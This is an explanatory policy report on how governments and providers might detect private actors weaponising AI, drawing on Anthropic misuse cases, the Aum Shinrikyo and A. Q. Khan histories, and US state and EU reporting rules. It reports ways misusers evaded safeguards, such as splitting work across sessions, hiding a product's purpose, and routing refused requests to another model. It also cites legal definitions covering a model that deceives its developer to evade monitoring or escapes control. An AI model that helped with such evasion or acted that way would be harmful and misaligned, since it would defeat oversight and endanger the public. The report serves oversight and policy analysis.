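# Tracking AI development to prevent private actors from secretly weaponising AI

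## What does it mean to weaponise AI in secret, and who could do it?

Tracking AI development means gathering information about who builds or uses capable AI systems, with what resources and for what purpose. Some governments already require the largest developers to report on their models. Researchers have proposed going much further, by counting the specialised chips that AI runs on and inspecting the buildings that house them. One motive is concern that a company, a group or an individual could turn AI into a weapon before anyone outside noticed. Private actors matter more with AI than they did with nuclear arms, because companies rather than states control most of the leading systems. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) saw no prospect that public institutions in democratic countries would soon match those companies in capital, workforce and know-how.

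Weaponising AI means building, adapting or using an AI system so that it causes or directly enables a serious physical or digital attack. The definition covers a drone that picks its own target and a chatbot that writes the steering code for a rocket, even if the rocket carries no AI. It excludes fraud, propaganda and surveillance, though they can do great damage. A private actor is any company, group or individual that is not part of a government, including a firm working under a government contract.

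Secretly weaponising AI can mean hiding the work itself, or doing it openly while hiding its purpose. Ordinary commercial confidentiality is different from both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, accepts that companies sometimes need to withhold information to protect trade secrets. It also finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop and test their most advanced models, and least of all about models kept inside the company. Because nearly every AI company keeps some of its work confidential, confidentiality alone is weak evidence of secret weaponisation.

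### Three things to track

An outsider could try to track the development of a capable model, its adaptation or use for harm, or the resulting weapon. These stages can involve different groups in different countries, as a recent case shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a cell of engineers in northern Yemen who used Claude in place of human programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. They test-fired one guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

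Someone watching Claude's development would have seen a US company making a general product for ordinary customers, and there would have been little sign of the weapon until the test, after much of the software work was done. Anthropic's computers recorded the engineers' use of Claude in between, but the record was fragmented because the engineers split the work across many sessions and concealed which product the software was for. Anthropic blocked many of the requests, but not all, and then banned the accounts. By then the cell had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

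Tracking development can give early warning, because few organisations can build a leading model and they need years of construction and purchasing to do it. But knowing that a model exists shows an observer what somebody could do with it, and very little about what anyone intends. Tracking use reveals much more about intent, although it requires watching a vast number of people, nearly all of them innocent. A finished weapon is the clearest sign, but it appears last. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources.

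### How a model comes about and reaches its users

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, a developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and software adjusts the weights each time the model makes an error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

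Compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimal points. In mid-2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a single chip would take roughly 40,000 years to finish the run, while a hundred thousand chips would take just under five months.

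Developers train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, in industrial-scale data centres. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known site, in Memphis, Tennessee, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. The biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

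Later steps can be far cheaper. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, which avoids most of the original expense if that model is already good. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Running a finished model to answer one question takes even less compute, but a company that serves millions of users or runs thousands of AI agents at once still needs many chips.

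How much an outsider can observe depends heavily on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider can keep logs, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up all of those powers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company cannot undo this step once it has released the weights. With internal deployment, only the company that made the model uses it, so the provider and the user are the same organisation.

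### Four routes to a weapon

A frontier developer could use its own unreleased model. In September 2026 Anthropic described two of its models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, as not accessible to the general public. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing. As a hypothetical example, suppose a few employees of a company with a similarly capable model used it to attack a competitor's network or help the company's leaders seize power. They would not need new chips or a new building, and only their employer would have logs of their work.

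The Yemeni cell instead misused a hosted model as a customer. It is doubtful that the cell was a private actor, since the Houthi movement governs much of northern Yemen. Anthropic's report describes clearer cases of private misuse, including by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its client organisations, using AI agents for nearly all of the work. Customers who misuse a hosted model need an account, or a stolen key to someone else's, and enough knowledge to use the model's answers.

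Someone who wants to avoid a provider altogether, such as a criminal group, can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on their own material and run it on their own machines without a customer account. One such model is GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a leading American model from December 2025, and found that its safeguards allow it to help develop software attacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research aims, refers to "unique forms of unmonitorable misuse".

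The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to estimates from different tests of different models. Epoch AI found a gap of about four months in general ability in the first months of 2026. For cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October, while AISI estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

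Hardware is a more serious obstacle for the largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning them takes so much compute and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Smaller models need far less. In August 2025 Epoch AI calculated that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers of small models often tune them to the tests, so the real lag may be longer. An individual can therefore run a model with last year's abilities at home, but would need to own or rent server hardware to run this year's open-weight models.

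The remaining route is to build AI into a physical weapon. Anthropic found a team in Russia, probably freelancers, that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. The drones were meant to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team wrote its code with Claude, rented a computer with a graphics chip to train its models, and loaded software onto real circuit boards. It had got as far as tests in simulation. Its members said they had funding from Russia's defence ministry and others, but Anthropic could not verify this.

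None of this required a frontier data centre. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a narrow model built for one military purpose can beat a general model at that task. Airframes are also easy to obtain. *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), an analysis from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), describes Mexican cartels that routinely use weaponised commercial drones against rivals and police. Putting AI on board is a further step, but these groups already have the drones and experience modifying them.

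| | Developer uses its own unreleased model | Customer misuses a hosted model | Someone adapts an open-weight model | Firm or group builds AI into hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely actor** | Frontier AI company, or a faction inside it | Criminals, armed groups, freelance engineers | Skilled individual, criminal group, firm with its own servers | Armed group, workshop, arms start-up |
| **Resources needed** | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the model, almost nothing extra for the misuse | An account and some expertise in the weapon | From one gaming card to a room of servers, plus engineering skill | Commercial parts, a small model, somewhere to test |
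| **Chips and electricity** | Huge, but the same as for lawful work | Lost in the provider's total | Small to moderate, like any other computing | Small: circuit boards, perhaps one rented machine |
| **Payments** | Large and routine | Small, sometimes through resellers or stolen cards | Hardware or a cloud bill; the download is usually free | Orders for parts and shipping |
| **Staff** | Many know the model, few need know the misuse | One person or a small team | One person or a small team | Engineers, builders, test crews |
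| **Account logs** | In the company's own hands | Detailed, in the provider's hands | None for the model on a private machine | Partial, if the builders also use a hosted model |
| **Physical materials** | None for a digital attack | Only if the product is physical | Only if the product is physical | Airframes, sensors, explosives, debris from tests |

No kind of trace is strong in all four columns. Data centres, for example, are the largest and most physical trace, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* follows their construction from satellite images and building permits, without anyone's cooperation. This method works for frontier developers, who make little effort to hide their buildings, but it can't detect a drone workshop or a gaming card. Even at a frontier company, it would show the same walls and cooling equipment whether the staff were curing diseases or attacking a power grid.

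Account logs help AI providers catch people who misuse their models. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. But this figure doesn't measure what share of the misuse Anthropic caught, and no such log exists for a model on a private machine. Logs do exist inside a frontier company, but outsiders would depend on the company, or on an employee willing to talk, to learn what they contain. Suppliers of parts and explosives might notice someone building drones, but they would have nothing to notice in a purely digital attack.

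Actors also move between routes, or use several together. One platform in Anthropic's report served virologists in regions where Anthropic does not sell Claude, and its operator set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Another user had Claude help design a surveillance system that ran entirely on local models. Anthropic cut off the engineering help but could not stop the system itself. Surveillance is not an attack in the sense used here, but a ban on an attacker has the same limits. Stricter monitoring of one route can therefore push some of the traffic onto another that nobody monitors.

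The Russian drone team left several kinds of traces: customer accounts, a rented machine and circuit boards. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Any scheme for tracking private weapons work has to address whether anyone can see what a team like this one is doing, and whether those who see it can tell what it is for.

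## How have secret private weapons programmes come to light?

Private AI weapons work is too recent to have much history, so the best evidence on how outsiders detect private weapons programmes comes from older technologies. Investigators and former participants have described two cases in unusual detail. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made nerve gas and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The network around Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold equipment for making nuclear weapons to several governments until late 2003.

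### Aum Shinrikyo's money, people and companies

In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the group's weapons work for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They interviewed key insiders, some on death row.

Aum started in 1984 as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that spiritual practice could avert the end of the world, and later that his followers should hasten it. The group grew from about 1,300 members in mid-1987 to 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, puts the Japanese membership at about 10,000 by 1995. Staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), estimated that Aum had 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia, and assets of more than $1 billion. Followers who entered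 the communes gave the group everything they owned, and one initiation rite cost thousands of dollars. Aum also owned a chain of computer shops and a Tokyo hospital, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported ten days after the attack.

Asahara lectured at universities, and many recruits came from them. The inner circle included a physicist from a steel company's research department, a graduate student in virology, a chemist with a master's degree and a newly qualified doctor. Aum bought rural land through a dummy company in 1990 and set up two more in 1993 to buy chemicals in bulk. But the chemist told Danzig and colleagues that he ordered his first equipment openly, through Aum's official companies, because he believed the work was defensive.

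The group also had tax advantages and legal protection from state interference, because the Tokyo government had recognised it as a religious corporation in 1989. Officials at first refused to recognise it after parents of young recruits complained, but they gave way when Aum's members confronted them in person and threatened to sue the governor.

Most of the weapons programme failed. In 1990 Aum carried out 20 to 40 releases of what it believed was a deadly toxin, but nobody noticed because the material was harmless. Its attempt to spread anthrax in 1993 also hurt no one. Aum had more success with chemical weapons, although the large factory it built to make them never worked as planned. About 100 followers worked on the factory, and the United Nations later put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. A laboratory made smaller amounts of the nerve agent sarin. Aum released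 sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 to stop three judges from ruling against it, killing eight people. The subway attack nine months later killed 14 and injured more than 6,000.

### Who knew what before the subway attack

From 1989, parents told the police that Aum was abducting and assaulting recruits. In November 1989, members of the group murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented recruits' families, along with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge was left in the family's flat. When investigators visited the group 16 days later, its leader, Asahara, was in Germany.

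In mid-1993, about 100 people in one Tokyo district complained of fumes from an Aum building, where members were spraying supposed anthrax. The police took samples, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the subway attack. That September, Australian customs officers searched the luggage of Asahara's party in Perth and found acid in bottles labelled as hand soap. A court fined two men, the head of Aum's biological programme and Asahara's doctor, for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft.

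Suppliers also saw parts of Aum's programme. The Senate subcommittee's staff found that some American companies grew suspicious of Aum's buyers and did not complete the sale, while others failed to ask the right questions or did not care. According to Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult’s Secret Search for Laser Weapons*, a Californian manufacturer spent about two weeks discussing a $400,000 industrial laser with an Aum buyer shortly before the attack. The group wanted to operate the laser from inside a sealed box, so the manufacturer's staff asked what it was for, and the answers puzzled them further. No American agency regarded Aum as dangerous at the time.

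The Japanese police came much closer to discovering Aum's sarin programme. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review on nippon.com, summarises a 2025 book by Takashi Kakimi, the most senior official overseeing the investigation. After the Matsumoto attack, police in Nagano prefecture focused their suspicion on a local resident. By early August they also knew that a judge in a case involving Aum was among the casualties, and that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. Police in Kanagawa prefecture had found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter printed before the attack. In July, residents near Aum's compound in Yamanashi prefecture had reported a strange smell. When officers went there, Aum refused to let them in, and they did not pursue the matter.

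At the end of September, the Kanagawa police told the National Police Agency about fumes that had killed plants near the compound. The agency ordered soil tests, and on 16 November its laboratory confirmed traces of sarin.

The police had connected the main warnings four months before the subway attack, but other problems delayed them. Senior officers feared for the lives of anyone who entered a sarin plant, and they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. They wanted to use Tokyo's elite investigators, who had no jurisdiction because Aum had not yet committed a known crime in the capital. Japan also had no law against making poison gas, so the police needed a specific murder, assault or kidnapping to charge.

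On 1 January 1995 the Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, reported the sarin traces on its front page, according to the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ). Aum destroyed most of its stocks and placed a Buddha statue at the factory entrance. That month Kyle Olson, an outside expert, judged that unnamed terrorists had used the Matsumoto attack as a rehearsal and would strike the Tokyo subway next.

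In February Aum members kidnapped a Tokyo notary official, who died in their custody. A fingerprint linked one of them to the crime, which gave the Tokyo police their own case against Aum, and they planned a raid for 22 March. Aum heard about the plan and attacked on 20 March to disrupt it. Six Aum followers were serving in the Tokyo police, though Kakimi can't say whether any of them leaked the date. Over the next five months the police carried out more than 500 raids and seized 66,000 items of evidence.

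Police action helped even when officers knew only part of what Aum was doing. In October 1990 they arrested three of its leaders over the fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the group was building a chemical weapons site there. Aum expected a search and dismantled the site. After the smell in July 1994, it probably destroyed the truck it had used in Matsumoto, so it had no tested way to spread sarin in Tokyo. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can badly disrupt such a programme even when it deters nobody.

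Danzig's team is more doubtful about intelligence. An informant who knew only about Aum's attempts to mine uranium would have called the group bizarre and basically harmless, while one who had seen only the chemical work would have described a capable organisation. Physical evidence was ambiguous too. Australian police found 29 dead sheep on a ranch that Aum had owned, with traces of a substance that sarin leaves behind, and concluded that the group had tested the gas there. A chemist the team consulted thought natural decay might explain the traces.

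### The A. Q. Khan network

Khan's network was only partly private, because he ran a state laboratory and his customers were governments, but most of his middlemen and manufacturers were private businesses. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch firm that did research on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He took designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and built up its enrichment programme, largely with Western parts. From 1987 he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya.

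Libya wanted a complete enrichment plant. The network divided the work among companies in several countries so that each manufacturer saw only part of the order. It shipped the goods through trading firms in Dubai and made false statements about what the goods were for. A Malaysian company that made thousands of components said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

Frits Veerman, a colleague of A. Q. Khan's in the Netherlands, warned their employer about him in the 1970s and later lost his job. The Dutch security service had its own suspicions. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in the 1970s, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so that it could follow him.

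By about 2000, American and British intelligence agencies knew a good deal about the sales. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in 2004 that its spies had penetrated the network over several years. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked at the Malaysian factory, later said he had been a CIA informant. The agencies delayed acting because an early arrest could have exposed their sources and left other suppliers in business. While they waited, Libya received centrifuges and drawings of a nuclear warhead.

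In October 2003 the owner of a German freighter, the BBC China, agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto on its way from Dubai to Libya. Searchers removed five containers of centrifuge parts, but another container of parts stayed on the ship and reached Libya the following spring. The seizure proved that Libya was still buying parts seven months into secret talks with Britain and the United States about giving up its weapons programme. Libya renounced the programme that December, though how much the seizure influenced that decision is still disputed. Inspectors then learned far more about Khan's network from Libya's records and equipment than they had from the ship. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, about 17 years after the first sale to Iran.

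| Signal | Who held it in the Aum case | Who held it in the Khan case |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | Chemical sellers, American equipment makers, later the Nagano police | Manufacturers in several countries, each with part of the order |
| **Property** | Villagers and land officials | The Malaysian factory's owners, trading firms in Dubai |
| **Staff** | Defectors and recruits' families | Veerman, and later Tinner |
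| **Complaints** | Local police in several prefectures | Khan's Dutch employer |
| **Intercepted shipments** | Australian customs, in 1993 | American, British, German and Italian authorities, in 2003 |
| **What led to action** | A kidnapping in Tokyo | Advance knowledge of one cargo, during talks with the buyer |

Most of these people had an innocent explanation for what they saw and no routine way to compare their observations with others'. The Khan case shows that pooling information doesn't guarantee quick action, because the agencies that knew most had reasons to wait.

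### What an AI project would give away

A secret AI project would also involve purchases and staff, but the purchases would reveal less about its purpose. After the subway attack, Asahara claimed that Aum's chemicals were for ordinary manufacturing, and experts who reviewed the list of chemicals for the Senate subcommittee did not believe him. An order for graphics chips would be harder to judge, because a weapons project and a video game studio may buy the same ones.

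Staff are a better source, but an AI project may need fewer of them. Secrecy hurt Aum badly because its leaders gave the technical work to trusted insiders, who often had the wrong skills. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) quotes Danzig saying at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". A group with a good AI model can get some of the missing expertise without recruiting anyone, as the Yemeni rocket engineers did with Claude. This removes potential informants and one of the main disadvantages of secrecy.

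Neighbours would notice very little of a secret AI weapons programme. Leaks from Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons work killed vegetation, but fine-tuning a model produces only some heat and fan noise. A drone workshop is a partial exception, because someone may see or hear its tests. Tracking shipments would also reveal less, since model weights can cross a border as a file. Investigators of A.Q. Khan's nuclear network faced this problem on a small scale when they found electronic copies of weapon designs on its members' computers and could not establish who else had them.

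Outsiders may also have less time to detect someone weaponising AI. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues estimate that a bomb-maker needs days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years. Someone who adapts a finished open-weight model skips the years of development that outsiders could have watched.

An ordinary violent crime finally brought the police to Aum, which had by then been killing people for six years. Many AI projects would never involve such a crime. A few freelancers writing targeting software, for example, may commit no other offence for the police to investigate. But the provider of a hosted model has logs more detailed than anything Aum's suppliers had.

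### The programmes nobody found

The public knows about Aum because it attacked and about Khan's network because intelligence agencies broke it up. A programme that stayed hidden, or that its members quietly abandoned, would not appear in the record. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum's, and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. Nobody knows what share of such attempts outsiders detect. If they detect half, two known cases suggest about four attempts in total, and if they detect a tenth, about 20.

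Later history doesn't settle the matter. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after Aum, senior American figures predicted terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Some 25 years later, no attack on that scale had happened. Perhaps few groups tried, or they found the work too difficult, or the police stopped some of them early.

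The known cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because large, violent and careless groups are more likely to get caught. But they can also leave out programmes that police stopped without knowing it. If Aum had given up for good after the 1990 arrests, the case would have been recorded as land fraud, and the police would never have known that they had stopped a weapons programme.

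Hindsight is another source of bias. Investigators who went back through Aum's past found warning signs such as smells, dummy companies and angry parents. Nobody has counted how many harmless groups would look much the same under such a search. Danzig and colleagues advise the police to pay attention to eccentric groups that seem harmless, but without that count we cannot tell how many innocent people this would put under suspicion. The finding that the police were slow is harder to attribute to bias, because Aum was one of the most conspicuous groups they could have faced, and a quieter one would have given them less to go on.

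## What must AI developers report today, and to whom?

As of December 2026, no federal law in the United States requires AI developers to tell the government what they are building. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements with a few large companies. California and the European Union have binding reporting rules in force, and rules in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. Each binding rule applies once a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than a set number of FLOP.

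### The federal order of 2023

The United States briefly had a broader system. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to require companies to report to the federal government. A company that was training, or intended to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to report its security measures, how it was training the model, who held the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much compute they supplied.

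These thresholds would have applied to very different organisations. Only a company with a large data centre could reach 10^26 FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100 chips more than nine months at 40% of their peak speed. A university laboratory or a small biotechnology firm could reach 10^23 FLOP, which would take 100 of the same chips about a month.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports that also covered work planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. State legislators later adopted the 10^26 figure, but not the lower threshold for biology or the duty to report computing clusters.

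### California's two tiers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 FLOP. This total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general purposes and adaptable to many tasks. Heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

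A smaller frontier developer has few reporting duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a short document with the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. With each release, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

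SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries and incident reports from the state's public-records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. From January 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature a yearly report on incidents, with names removed and figures combined. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish if they explain why and keep the originals for five years.

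The definition of an incident matters most for detecting weapons work. "Catastrophic risk" means that a frontier model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

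A developer must report harm of this kind within 15 days of discovering it. The same deadline applies to deaths or injuries resulting from stolen weights or loss of control over a model. It also applies if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

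Misuse on the scale Anthropic has described would rarely meet this test. The Yemeni cell was building conventional rockets, which are not among the listed types of weapon. California would require a report of the ShinyHunters data theft only if the AI had acted without meaningful human oversight and the damage had exceeded $1 billion. Anthropic published both cases voluntarily. Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model would have a finished model to adapt, but the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to death or injury.

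Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, legislators narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and counted certain types of incident only if they caused actual harm. They also replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with the confidential summaries.

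The maximum penalty under SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which for a large company is small compared with the cost of a leading model. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from large developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

### Can California check what it receives?

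*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. They describe an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and public bodies verify the results. One purpose is to collect evidence for later policy, since legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed.

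The text of the law supports the sceptics on this point. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter a data centre, examine computers or demand a developer's records. The attorney general could seek records in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to bring one. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

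It is also unsettled which companies the rules should cover. A company that passes 10^26 FLOP of training compute currently has to identify itself. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend improvements to the definitions of covered companies by January 2027, and to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify which companies meet them.

### New York and Illinois

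New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

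The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same definition of an incident, but a stricter reporting deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has happened.

New York also requires a form of registration. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in the state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more.

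This would help officials find out who is behind a developer. They would learn little about what it is training, because the law's list of required details does not include models, data centres or customers. But the office can ask for further information in the statement, so New York could obtain more without a new law.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file disclosure statements every year, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, in addition to any other penalties.

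Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed its framework and met the related duties. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment can't depend on the findings and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor might come across a hidden weapons project while checking how the company manages internal use, but the law does not require auditors to look for one.

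*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of leading models will operate in all three states. More states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, points to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

All three states allow their officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, but none requires it. If state agencies don't share these reports, they could take months to connect related warnings, as Japan's police forces did with Aum.

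### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. A company may therefore have to report a particular model during training, which none of the three states requires. Providers that publish a model's weights must still notify the Commission.

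*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) is a guide for company staff by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It says that the safety duties bind every company that has deployed such a model in the EU, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice sets out how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it meets the requirements.

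Under the code, a company has between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

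The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
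| **Trigger** | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10^25 FLOP, for models deployed in the EU |
| **Registration** | None | Company and owners, every two years | Company and owners, every year | Each model, within two weeks |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days under the code |
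| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| **Outside checks** | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | External evaluators for most new models under the code |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

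### Voluntary promises in Washington

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says it fits the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the tests used to decide this may be classified.

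At the White House in early August, officials presented leading AI companies with a framework for reviewing these models. The administration chose not to publish it, so the details come from press reports. According to the Fortune reporter Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, a developer can choose to give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The government would hold the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and limit access by the company's own employees.

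The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined which abilities count as state-of-the-art or what counts as a national security risk. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that most worry US officials.

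Before a model reaches customers, a review of this kind might reveal that the model could help build weapons. But officials reportedly told companies to submit models nearly ready for launch, and a company that meant to keep its model for secret use would not be preparing to launch it. Such a company could also decline to take part.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give oversight staff enough authority, commission outside assessments and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

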